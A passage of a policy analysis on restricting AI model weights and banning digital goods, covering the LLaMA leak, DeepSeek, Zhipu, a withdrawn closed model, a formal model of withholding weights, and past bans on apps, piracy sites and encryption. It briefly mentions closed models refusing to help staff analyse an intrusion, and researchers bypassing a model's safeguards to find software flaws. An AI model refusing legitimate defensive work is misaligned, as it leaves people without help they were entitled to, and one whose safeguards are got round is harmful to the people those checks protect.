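Equivalent models made elsewhere can also replace a restricted one. If the insurer had to give up K3 but another developer published a legal model just as good, the insurer would lose little and an attacker would lose nothing. Input restrictions, such as chip controls and measures against distillation, are the main way to limit equivalent models. The Entity List is also an input restriction, because it limits what suppliers can send to a developer.

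### LLaMA: a leak and 403 takedowns

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, and offered the weights only to researchers and officials whose applications it approved. Someone leaked them a week later. On March 20, Meta asked GitHub, a code-sharing site, to remove a project called llama-dl, which Meta said hosted LLaMA or helped people download it. In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), Meta claimed that most of the other users' copies of the project also infringed its copyright, so GitHub applied the request to the whole network of 403 projects.

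Meta also asked Hugging Face to take down a LLaMA page, and osanseviero posted the request on the site for discussion in *Legal issue(s)*. The post linked to a second LLaMA page for the rest of the conversation, but a commenter replied that the link was dead.

The figure of 403 shows that the project had spread widely within 17 days of the leak, but it isn't a count of people who had the weights. Some users may have copied the project without downloading the model, and others could have got the model without GitHub. Without download counts from before and after the notice, the figure can't show how much the takedowns slowed the spread. The takedowns didn't reassure two senators, who complained in June that LLaMA was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight", according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*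 (2023).

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) compared the weekly GitHub activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers with that of about 4,800 programmers who had worked on projects unrelated to AI. The researchers' activity dipped in the first week after LLaMA appeared, perhaps because they were trying out the new model. It then rose by 40% to 140% relative to the other group, depending on the method and period.

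Habibi's comparison starts with Meta's announcement, not the leak, so it combines the effects of approved and unapproved access. OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on March 14 could also have increased interest in language models generally. Activity still rose, though by less, in a comparison that ended just before that date. Habibi found that public code contributions rose mainly among academics, many of whom could have applied to Meta for the weights. The increase might therefore have happened without the leak.

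On July 18, less than five months after the leak, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 under a licence that allowed commercial use. By 2024 it was reporting nearly 350 million downloads of its Llama models, a figure Björkegren cites. Because those downloads followed Meta's decision to publish, they don't show how far the leaked version would have spread if Meta had kept trying to stop it.

The original LLaMA licence forbade commercial use. A student could ignore that at little risk, but Meta would have had good reason to sue an insurer that built its claims software on leaked weights. The licence may therefore have mattered more for lawful business use than the takedowns did, though there are no figures on company use to confirm this.

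### DeepSeek: the app and the weights

In early 2025 several governments restricted DeepSeek's app, which sent users' questions to servers in China. In Italy the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores on January 29, after the privacy authority asked how it used personal data. The authority found DeepSeek's answers inadequate and stopped the company from processing Italian users' data, according to ANSA's *Privacy authority opens probe into DeepSeek* (2025). Taiwan, Australia and some American states, including New York and Texas, barred the app from government devices. South Korea suspended new downloads in mid-February, but DeepSeek's website stayed open there, according to GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*.

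South Korea has the best figures on use, but they mostly describe the weeks before the suspension. Korea Economic Daily's *"Privacy Concerns"... China's DeepSeek Usage Plummets Amid Warnings* gives daily counts from a company that tracks app use. DeepSeek had 191,556 daily users on January 28, 96,751 two days later and 74,688 on February 4. On February 4, the interior ministry also told government bodies to be careful with AI chatbots, and more ministries and companies blocked DeepSeek. New installations fell even faster than use, from 171,257 to 20,452 a day.

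About four fifths of the fall in daily users had happened by January 30, before the ministry's warning, and all of it happened before South Korea suspended downloads. The newspaper attributes the decline to privacy concerns. But use peaked during the Lunar New Year holiday, when many people had time to try an app they had just seen on the news, and many of them would probably have stopped using it anyway.

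DeepSeek's app later lost ground in China too, even though the government hadn't banned it there. Average monthly downloads fell by more than 72% from about 81 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate*. Users were complaining about quality and waiting for a delayed new model.

There seems to be no public count of DeepSeek's Korean users after the suspension, which would be the most direct measure of its effect. ChatGPT's figures are a weak substitute. Asia Business Daily's *"Untrustworthy DeepSeek" Ban Spreads* reported that ChatGPT's daily users in South Korea rose 13% between February 16 and 18, from 760,766 to 855,979, and attributed the increase partly to the suspension. But February 16 was a Sunday and February 18 a Tuesday, so part of the increase may come from people returning to work after the weekend. ChatGPT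 had also been growing for weeks in South Korea and worldwide.

DeepSeek returned to South Korean app stores on April 28 after a suspension. Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025) reported that the privacy commission had by then found that the app had transferred users' data and questions without permission. The problem was with DeepSeek's service, and the suspension applied only to the app. A Korean hospital could still run R1's weights on its own machines, which would have sent nothing to DeepSeek.

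A regulator worried about personal data could reasonably restrict DeepSeek's app and leave the weights alone, so the continued availability of the weights doesn't mean that the app restrictions failed. Keeping people from using DeepSeek's models at all would have required action against hosts and companies too, and the app's user counts can't show how well that would have worked.

Use of Chinese models grew quickly worldwide in the same weeks. Their share of the global market rose from 3% to 13% within two months of R1's release, according to figures from the research organisation RAND cited in *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an unsigned commentary on the Fable order. This growth shows that a handful of national and government-device bans were far too narrow to stop the models' spread elsewhere. R1 was also new, cheap and famous, so the growth doesn't show that the restrictions attracted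 users.

### Zhipu: a listing followed by better models

Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025. If the listing worked as intended, it should mainly have made Zhipu's later models worse or fewer than they would otherwise have been.

Zhipu's later models performed well. It published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under a licence with few conditions. According to press coverage cited in *Quantitative Analysis*, the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on several long programming tests at a sixth of the cost. David Sacks called it "just a tick below Opus 4.8". By late June, OpenRouter's customers were sending GLM-5.2 about 300 billion tokens a day.

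These figures date from 17 months after the listing, and there are no comparable figures from just before it. Over those months the whole market grew, other developers published research and models that Zhipu could learn from, and the company got better at its work. With free access to American chips, Zhipu might have released a model as good as GLM-5.2 much earlier. The listing didn't stop Zhipu from approaching the frontier, but nobody has measured how much it slowed the company.

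AISI's estimates are also evidence against a large delay. They show open models narrowing the gap with closed models in hacking ability between 2025 and July 2026. If export controls had been holding Chinese developers back more and more, the gap would probably have grown. But the estimates cover all leading open models, not just Zhipu's, and closed developers may have slowed for unrelated reasons.

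### Fable 5: a closed model withdrawn in a day

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12, the US government ordered the company to block access by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow weakness in the safeguards didn't justify recalling a model used by "hundreds of millions of people".

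The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day (also reported in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). For more than two weeks, nobody outside the company could lawfully use Fable 5, and there was no public copy of the weights to run instead. The government could not have cut off access to K3 in the same way with a single letter.

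Withdrawal also gave Anthropic time to repair the model. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says a new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic could apply the filter to every user at once, whereas people can keep running an old version of an open model after its developer publishes a safer one.

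The order did much less about equivalent models. Anthropic found that many weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could also identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model that Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in this result, which doesn't mean that those models matched Fable 5 in general. But if the result is correct, withdrawing Fable 5 didn't deprive anyone of the particular ability that alarmed the government.

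The table gives competitors' shares of input tokens on OpenRouter during that time, as reported in *Quantitative Analysis*. The Zhipu figures exclude an older model, GLM-5.1.

| Week | Anthropic | Zhipu, without GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek | OpenAI | Google | Total tokens, trillions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2–8 | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 3.4% | 10.5% | 24 |
| June 9–15 | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 2.9% | 8.7% | 29 |
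| June 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 4.3% | 7.7% | 32 |
| June 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 4.5% | 7.3% | 32 |

The commentary concludes that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost. The order may have helped GLM, but the timing suggests that the launch of GLM-5.2 on June 16 mattered more. Use of GLM-5.1 fell from about 63 billion tokens a day to between 36 and 50 billion in the three days after Fable 5 went offline, one of which was a Monday. It should have risen if customers had rushed from Fable 5 to Zhipu. Use of GLM-5.1 jumped to 231 billion tokens on the day Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, then fell sharply once customers had moved to the new model.

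Leaving out GLM-5.1 also exaggerates Zhipu's rise. Before the order, Zhipu already had nearly 2% of OpenRouter's traffic, or 63 billion tokens a day. With both models counted, it had about 7% in the last week of June, a gain of a little over five percentage points rather than almost seven. The figures may have other gaps, since the eight developers in the full data account for practically all traffic in the first two weeks, leaving no room for GLM-5.1 or smaller developers.

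Anthropic's losses were modest. It handled about 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before Fable 5 came out and 5.6 trillion in the last week of June, when the model was still offline. Its volume grew by more than a fifth, while the market grew by a third. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies had built anything that depended on it. An order against a model that thousands of companies had used for a year would probably drive away many more customers.

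The order drew a lot of attention. Anthropic's statement on X had 13.3 million views, and its announcement of the suspension attracted more discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, than the launch had. The Hacker News post about the model's return got 60 votes and 12 comments. People who became curious about Fable 5 because of the order had to wait until July to use it, whereas they could have used a model with public weights right away.

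### Whom does withholding delay?

Stopping a model from spreading improves security only if it delays attackers more than it delays defenders. Commey (2026) examines this in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, using a mathematical model of a laboratory deciding whether to publish the weights of an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence.

While the laboratory withholds the weights, other people look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through an intermediary, build their own or wait for another developer to publish something similar. Commey combines all these routes into one rate for each group, written λ. The chance that a member of the group has found a substitute after t years is:

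1 − e^(−λt)

In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries such as foreign states and organised criminals find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year, or after about 13 months on average. Defenders, such as hospitals and the volunteers who maintain free software, find them at a rate of 0.70 a year, or after about 17 months. Adversaries are faster because they can steal weights or set up false accounts, while a hospital generally has to follow the rules.

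After one year, 61% of adversaries have a substitute (1 − e^(−0.95)) and 50% of defenders do (1 − e^(−0.70)). The gap peaks at about 11 percentage points after about 15 months and then shrinks. After three years, 94% of adversaries and 88% of defenders have a substitute.

Publishing the weights gives everyone the model at once, so it helps only those who would otherwise still be without one. The next table shows this for the end of the first year and includes a third group, casual misusers, who might try something harmful with a model they can easily get but wouldn't steal or build one. Commey suggests treating their rate as close to zero.

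| | Have a substitute after a year if the laboratory withholds | Gain access if it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 50% | 50% |
| Casual misusers | About 0% | About 100% |

The first two rows support publishing, because withholding a model leaves more defenders than adversaries without it. For example, closed models refused to help Hugging Face's staff analyse an intrusion, and the staff were lucky that Zhipu had published GLM-5.2 the month before.

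### Why the comparison doesn't settle whether to publish

Casual misusers could easily reverse the result. Suppose a defender with the model prevents as much harm as a sophisticated adversary with it causes, and the two groups are equally large. Publishing then brings a net benefit of 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11. Casual misusers gain almost the full amount, 1, so publishing is worse than withholding if, as a group, they would do more than about 11% as much harm with the model as the sophisticated adversaries would.

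A laboratory that withholds a model's weights can still publish them if it later finds that defenders badly need them. But once it has published them, it can't get the copies back, even if it later finds that the model helps people make pathogens. Commey represents this with a one-time penalty for publishing, which in the baseline is 0.38 for a model released with safeguards and 0.52 for one released with almost none.

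Commey then compares four policies on a single scale of social benefit, where higher is better. In the baseline case, the best policy is to give the model to selected defenders first and publish it with safeguards 1.72 years later, which scores −1.07. Publishing it with safeguards immediately scores almost as well, at −1.11. Keeping the model under the laboratory's control scores −1.46, and publishing it with minimal safeguards scores −1.96.

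Safeguards affect these results even though skilled users can remove them. The baseline assumes that they deter 62% of casual misuse and make legitimate defensive work 13% less effective. Some people who could remove safeguards wouldn't bother, which answers a common objection to testing open models, that their safeguards are worthless because anyone can remove them.

Raising the cost of irreversibility from 0.38 to about 0.73 would put permanent control ahead of immediate publication, though still behind giving defenders a head start. Nobody knows whether the right number is 0.38, 0.73 or something far higher. It depends mainly on how likely a published model is to contribute to a catastrophe, and disagreements about open weights are usually about that likelihood.

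A head start is useful only if defenders act on it before adversaries find a substitute and before the laboratory publishes. If μ is the rate at which the selected defenders put their protection in place and τ is the length of the head start, the probability that a typical defender manages this is:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ is the adversaries' rate. Commey sets μ at 2.5 a year, which means a fix takes nearly five months to deploy on average. At that rate, a delay of sixty days, as in the earlier example of a staged release, has only a 31% chance of success. Even a delay of 1.72 years has no more than about a 72% chance, because some adversaries find a substitute before the defenders are ready. A government that wanted a short delay to work would therefore need to help defenders install fixes faster, for example by paying the maintainers of widely used free software.

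Commey also ran the comparison with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate publication with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and publication with minimal safeguards in 6.8%. These percentages depend on which assumptions Commey chose to include, so they aren't probabilities. With a wider range of assumptions, permanent control came out best in 32.3% of combinations, almost as often as immediate publication with safeguards.

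### How the model fits Kimi K3

Commey chose the rates to illustrate the argument rather than estimating them from data. They look slow for models that other developers will soon match. AISI's gap of four to seven months implies that an open model as good at hacking as today's best closed one may appear within about half a year, well before the average waits of 13 and 17 months. Commey points out that some people may be unable to use a substitute once it is released, and a hospital without chips or engineers could wait much longer. But the release of a strong open model would still give both groups a substitute at nearly the same time, whereas Commey's formula assumes they find substitutes independently.

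Casual misusers would get a substitute then too. They don't need 64 chips, because hosts sell access cheaply. AISI had models attack a simulated computer network and estimated that an attempt using 100 million tokens would cost, at advertised prices, roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. These estimates leave out the other things a real attack needs, such as skill and a way into the target. Still, casual misusers gain the most from the first open model with a dangerous ability, and much less from the second or third.

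The case for withholding a model is therefore strongest when the model can do something dangerous that no public model can. One example would be a future American open model that was the first to give useful help with a biological weapon, because almost no casual misuser would have a substitute.

Restricting a model does not reduce the abilities of an adversary state that already has an equivalent one, but it may deprive defenders of a tool. If America banned hosting K3, for example, Chinese state hackers could keep using it, while an American hospital that relied on a host would lose it. Under Commey's equations, such a ban would still be worthwhile if it prevented enough casual misuse. But people who wanted to misuse K3 could turn to foreign hosts, so the ban would probably prevent less misuse than Commey assumes.

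Commey also warns against relying on a laboratory's own preference. Controlled access brings in subscription revenue whether or not it gives defenders any useful time, so a closed developer may favour more restriction than is good for society. An open developer may favour too little, since publishing a model may win users and undercut rivals while other people suffer the harm from any misuse.

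## Do bans on digital goods draw attention to them or reduce their use?

Bans on websites, apps and software often draw attention to them and also reduce their use. News of a ban makes people curious, and some look for a way around it, but in the cases with good data the banned service still lost users. Governments have reduced use most when they could reach nearly all the suppliers and when users had a decent legal alternative. A ban on using Kimi K3 would probably work on most companies, but much less well on hobbyists and hardly at all on hostile states.

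### Attention, evasion and total use

In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer for $50 million over an aerial picture of her house, part of a collection documenting the California coast. Before the lawsuit, the picture had been downloaded six times, twice by Streisand's lawyers. In the month after the news spread, the collection's website had more than 420,000 visits. Mike Masnick, who now defends open weights against Anthropic, later coined the term "Streisand effect" for when an attempt to suppress something draws more attention to it.

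People also use the term to mean more evasion or more total use. Suppose 1,000 American companies use K3 when the government bans it. Thousands of people read about the model for the first time, 200 of the companies move to a foreign host, and the other 800 stop using it. Attention and evasion have both risen, but total use has fallen by 80%. A ban meant to reduce use has backfired only if total use rises.

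Famous failures are a poor guide to how often bans backfire, because people rarely hear about the attempts that succeed. Streisand's photograph is famous because her lawsuit drew attention to it. China's block on Twitter, in force since 2009, is an example of a ban that worked. In 2014 about 1.7% of internet users in Hong Kong, where Twitter was legal, posted on it each day, compared with roughly 0.026% in mainland China. Hong Kong is more international, which accounts for some of the gap. But anyone on the mainland could have reached Twitter with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country, and the government rarely punished people for using one. Most people apparently didn't think Twitter was worth the trouble when Chinese alternatives were easily available.

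The Streisand effect is also likely to be largest for things that hardly anyone has heard of. Newspapers around the world covered K3 within days of its release, so a ban would bring it less additional attention.

### China's block on Instagram

China suddenly blocked Instagram on September 29, 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. In a sample of 419,279 posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China, the average number of users a day fell 47%, from 6,368 before the block to 3,376 afterwards. Anyone who still posted from the mainland must have been evading the block with a VPN or something similar. VPN Express, which had been the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China, was sixth a day later.

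Millions of people probably learned to evade censorship, but Instagram still lost about half its users after the block. Those who stayed had previously received more likes and comments than those who left, which suggests that habit and friends kept them there.

People who had installed a VPN to keep using Instagram could now also reach sites that China had blocked for years, which the government presumably didn't want. Political scientists call this a gateway effect. The number of new Twitter accounts in mainland China jumped by more than 600% on the day of the block. Twitter use in Hong Kong did not jump, so the protests alone can't explain the increase. Most of the new users followed entertainers and athletes, but within days they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as existing users.

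A ban on K3 could have a similar effect. A programmer who opened an account with a host in Singapore to keep using K3 would find other restricted models available there too. If the US government banned models one at a time, each new ban could therefore make the earlier ones slightly less effective.

The Instagram figures cover only people who tagged their location, for about a month after the block. VPNs became harder to use in China from November 2014, so more people may have given up Instagram later.

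### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's privacy regulator announced a ban on ChatGPT on March 31, 2023, and OpenAI cut off access from Italy until late April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) measured the effect on programmers by comparing 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. Its main measure was releases, the finished versions of software that programmers publish for others to install.

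Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4% published a release on a given day. In the first two working days of the ban, the Italian rate fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, relative to the other countries. The difference then disappeared.

This is weak evidence that the ban hurt programmers. Their total activity on GitHub didn't fall, and programmers who listed no organisation showed no effect. Of the sixteen estimates of the ban's effect in the paper's main table, only the drop in releases is statistically significant. With that many comparisons, one significant result could easily arise by chance, although Kreitmeir and Raschky named releases as their preferred measure.

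The evidence that Italians evaded the ban is better. On the first working day after the ban, Italian searches for VPNs were 52 points higher on Google's 100-point scale than other countries' searches would predict. The increase faded over the next three days. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entrances to an anonymity network, was about 9% higher over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that Italians quickly found ways around the ban and went back to work. That is plausible, but they had no count of Italian ChatGPT users. Total use could have fallen by half while VPN searches soared, as happened with Instagram.

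ChatGPT also had only one supplier, which obeyed the regulator. If a regulator had ordered a single host to stop offering K3, that host's customers would have switched to another host without needing a VPN.

### Blocking one piracy site or many

British courts ordered the six largest internet providers to block one piracy site, The Pirate Bay, in 2012, then 19 more sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) studied the browsing records of people who had agreed to let a research company track them, including 24,620 people for the 2014 blocks. Everyone faced the same blocks, so they compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all. If the blocks changed behaviour, heavy users should have changed more.

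| What the courts blocked | Visits to the blocked sites | Visits to other pirate sites | Visits to VPN sites | Visits to paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, 2012 | Down 80% to 95% | Up on similar sites | Up | No lasting change |
| 19 sites, 2013 | Down 80% to 90% | Down on file-storage sites, unclear on others | Up | Up 8% |
| 53 sites, 2014 | Down 88% | Down | Unclear | Up 7% to 12% |

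The Pirate Bay lost most of its visitors when it was blocked in 2012, but they went to other pirate sites. Danaher and colleagues think later blocks did more because they made piracy less convenient. Someone who loses access to one pirate site probably knows another, but if they lose twenty, they have to find a new site, learn how it works and risk malware, so they may decide that Netflix is easier.

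The blocks differed in more than the number of sites. Netflix had opened in Britain only in January 2012, so people who lost access to The Pirate Bay that May had a much less established legal alternative than those who lost access to 53 sites in 2014.

The 7% to 12% increase in the use of paid services was also small, amounting to one extra viewing session per affected person every four to six months. The study follows people for only three months after each block, and heavy users' visits to unblocked pirate sites were already gradually falling before the 2014 blocks. The research programme behind the study receives money from the film industry's trade association, although Danaher and colleagues report that nobody outside the team controlled the work. Newer research also found a rise in legal viewing but mixed effects on unblocked pirate sites, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking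 Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*.

The British results are evidence against the selective bans the White House reportedly prefers. A ban on K3 alone would resemble the block on The Pirate Bay, since customers could move to Zhipu's GLM-5.3 or another cheap Chinese model, often at the same host. Such a ban might be enough if K3 had a specific security flaw, but it would do little to raise closed developers' prices. Barring all Chinese models would be more like the 2014 blocks, and more customers would probably pay for a closed model.

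### Closing a site that holds the files

In January 2012 the American government shut down Megaupload, a file-storage site that held many pirated films. Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, compared digital film sales and rentals in 12 countries. The month before the closure, Megaupload and its sister site had reached about 17% of internet users in Spain but under 2% in the United States. Legal sales rose more in countries where Megaupload had been more popular, as expected if the closure caused the increase. Danaher and Smith estimate that the closure raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5% to 8.5% over the next 18 weeks.

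By contrast, *Piracy and box office movie revenues* (Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer, 2017) found that the closure of Megaupload reduced films' box office revenue on average, and that only films opening in many cinemas earned more. One possible reason is that piracy had given smaller films publicity. If so, a ban can hurt legal sellers by removing the attention that illegal copies brought them.

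The closure of kino.to, a German site for pirated streams, had much less effect on viewers. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018) followed 20,000 people in Germany and three other countries for *Catch Me If You Can*, and found that users quickly switched to other unlicensed sites. An earlier version of the research found that the site's users cut their piracy by 30% over four weeks, according to TorrentFreak's *Shutting Down Pirate Sites is Ineffective, European Commission Finds* (2015). *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure* reported that new sites then appeared, and warned that the more fragmented market might be harder to police.

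Megaupload stored the films, so closing it also broke links on many other sites. Kino.to only collected links to films stored elsewhere. Although Hugging Face stores K3's weights, ordering it to remove them would be more like closing kino.to, because copies would remain elsewhere.

### TikTok in India, Nepal and the United States

India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in June 2020, when TikTok had around 200 million users there, according to ISAS's *India's Tryst with TikTok*. An economist working for Meta compared the time Indians spent on Meta's apps with the time spent in a weighted average of countries that had followed the same trend before the ban. Nine months later, time on Instagram had risen by 150% in India and about 25% in the comparison group. Time on Facebook had risen by more than 60% in India and not at all in the comparison group.

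Meta used these figures to defend itself in an antitrust case, where it benefited from showing that TikTok was a serious competitor. Some of the increase probably came from Reels, the short-video feature Instagram launched in India just after the ban, but the difference is too large to dismiss. The figures show where people went, but there seems to be no good count of how many kept using TikTok through a VPN.

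Indian start-ups gained much less from the TikTok ban than Meta did. According to TIME's *What Happened When India Banned TikTok*, most local alternatives eventually folded while audiences got used to Meta's Reels and YouTube's Shorts. An American ban on Chinese models might likewise help Anthropic and OpenAI more than start-ups with open models. TikTok's worldwide user base roughly doubled between 2020 and 2024, so losing India didn't stop its growth elsewhere. This isn't evidence that the ban drew attention to the app, because TikTok was already growing fast.

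Even a brief interruption can change habits. TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, just before a ban was due to begin. Americans used Instagram 58% to 72% more during the outage than at the same time on earlier weekends. Traffic to TikTok then averaged about 30% below its previous level for a week and took several more weeks to recover, according to *Does TikTok Promote or Cannibalize Music Streaming?* (2024, updated after the outage). Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores until mid-February, which may have slowed the recovery.

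*Regulating Social Media* (Khatiwada, Ciuba and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 108 TikTok users in Nepal in August 2024, right after the government lifted a nine-month ban. Many were sceptical of the ban but accepted it and moved to other platforms, while some dedicated users kept accessing TikTok. The survey can't show what share of users gave up TikTok, because people who had left it for good were less likely to take part.

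Social apps are probably easier to ban than AI models in one respect. TikTok becomes less useful when a person's friends and favourite performers leave, so a ban that drives some people away gives others less reason to stay. In an experiment about the proposed American ban, people valued other social apps much more highly if everyone was going to lose TikTok than if only they were. An insurer that runs K3 on its claims letters doesn't need anyone else to use it, although the model would eventually become less useful if fewer programmers wrote tools for it.

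### Encryption software in the 1990s

Encryption software is more like model weights than are websites and apps, which stop working when the company behind them shuts them down. A copied encryption program keeps working wherever someone takes it.

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Other people put it on the internet, and copies soon spread abroad despite American export controls. Customs officials investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges. The investigation made PGP famous. In 1997 its supporters legally exported the source code of a new version as printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. The controls evidently did little to keep PGP from people determined to get it.

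The export controls held back commercial products much more. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered Americans a version with 128-bit encryption keys and gave most foreigners one with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one in eight days, using about 120 workstations and two larger machines. Most foreigners used the encryption that came with the browser instead of looking for something stronger. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 1996 that the controls had also made strong encryption less available inside the United States, partly because companies preferred to sell the same product everywhere.

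Strong encryption became standard in browsers worldwide only after the US government relaxed its export rules in January 2000, which suggests the controls delayed ordinary commercial use by roughly five years. This estimate is very rough, because a patent on a widely used encryption method also limited its use until September 2000, and few people shopped online in 1995. Foreign companies met some of the demand. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999, though the count doesn't show how many people used them.

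A restriction that leaves ordinary users with worse tools can cause security problems long after it ends. In 2015, researchers discovered that many websites still accepted weak export-grade keys and that attackers could trick some browsers into using them.

### The DVD code that fitted on a T-shirt

In October 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, helped publish DeCSS, a program that unscrambled films on DVDs. Film studios wrote to websites that carried it, and in January 2000 they sued the publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*. A judge ordered the magazine to remove the program. It complied but linked to copies on other sites. By July it had linked to nearly 500 of them, and the judge then banned the links too. Protesters printed versions of the code on T-shirts and rewrote it as a poem.

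The film studios' lawsuit over DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, clearly drew attention to it, and many people posted the program because the studios wanted it gone. It is less clear how much the lawsuit increased use, because the program was already on many websites before the case began and no one knows how many people would have used it if the studios had ignored it.

The law was much better at keeping DVD copying out of mainstream American business than at stopping free copying programs, which remained easy to find throughout the legal fights. 321 Studios, which sold software for copying DVDs, closed in 2004 after losing in court. RealNetworks, a much larger company, launched a copying program called RealDVD in 2008, and a judge stopped sales within days. RealNetworks agreed in 2010 to pay $4.5 million and abandon the product. By then, many customers were moving to streaming, so the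 law had kept well-known companies out of the market for almost as long as it lasted.

K3 would be harder to share than DeCSS because its weights take about 35 hours to download on a 100-megabit connection. That delay matters to a student but not to a company that hosts models.

### When bans reduced use

Bans worked best when the government could reach almost all the suppliers. One company controlled ChatGPT and one controlled TikTok, and both stopped serving the country concerned. The Pirate Bay had many rivals, so blocking it achieved little until courts blocked the rivals too. The suppliers a government must reach depend on what the ban is meant to stop, since few places can run a model as large as K3 but many can store a copy.

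Legal substitutes also helped bans reduce use. Indians had Instagram and YouTube, and British film fans increasingly had Netflix. Chinese Instagram users had no close replacement, which may be why so many of them got a VPN.

People with little reason to evade a ban were more likely to give up, and the speed of a ban seems to affect how much reason they have. A sudden block interrupts conversations and unfinished work, so people look for a way back in. China slowed Google down for years before blocking it completely in 2014, perhaps so that users would leave gradually. American officials could do something similar with purchasing rules and quiet pressure on companies, which would probably attract less attention than a sudden ban.

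Companies in the encryption and DVD cases also feared losing their business, so Netscape changed its product and RealNetworks withdrew its own. Volunteers kept sharing PGP and DeCSS under threat of prosecution. The files stayed in circulation in both cases, but the law still determined what most customers could buy.

### Would a ban on K3 meet these conditions?

The table applies the four conditions to an American ban on hosting and using K3, assuming that American open models such as Amazon's Ergo stay legal.

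| Condition | Hobbyists | Companies | Hostile states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | No, foreign hosts would take their money | Mostly, since American law reaches the large hosts | No, a state needs only one copy |
| Legal substitute | Yes, for most purposes | Yes, though often at a higher price | They can build or copy their own models |
| Little motive to evade | True of casual users, not of enthusiasts | True unless the savings are very large | No |
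| Much to lose | No, unless the government prosecutes individuals | Yes | No |

Hobbyists would probably split as Instagram's users did. Someone who occasionally asks K3 for help with code could switch to Ergo without much regret. Someone who has spent months adapting K3, or who wants a model without safeguards, would have a strong reason to keep using K3. Evasion would also be easier than in China or Britain, because American internet providers don't generally block foreign websites. A hobbyist would need only an account with a foreign host, although TorrentFreak reports that copyright holders are lobbying for such blocks. Renting 32 chips for three hours at Hyperstack's price and loading a private copy of K3 onto them would cost about $190.

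A ban should therefore deter newcomers more than established users, which is a reason to act early if the government acts at all. It might also discourage some casual misusers, the group that matters most in Commey's calculations about withholding weights. But any who moved to foreign hosts would be harder for American investigators to watch.

Most companies meet the conditions. If our insurer had to give up K3, it could buy Claude Opus 4.8 or Grok 4.5 the same day. Some use would continue through employees' personal accounts, foreign subsidiaries and suppliers that had built K3 into their own software. The encryption and DVD cases suggest that this remaining use would be a small share of large companies' open use before the ban.

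Start-ups are harder to predict. One that can survive only with a cheap model has a strong motive to evade a ban and little to lose. However, it probably also hopes to raise money, sell to large customers or be acquired, and any investor, large customer or acquirer would ask which models it uses. Fear of failing that check might deter it more than fear of prosecution.

A hostile state meets none of the conditions, and the history of encryption is less reassuring for the government in this case. Export controls on encryption helped American intelligence agencies even though PGP had spread abroad, because many foreigners sent messages with whatever weak encryption came with their software. A state planning a cyberattack, by contrast, will choose its tools deliberately, and it has no reason to use a weaker model just because American companies have to.
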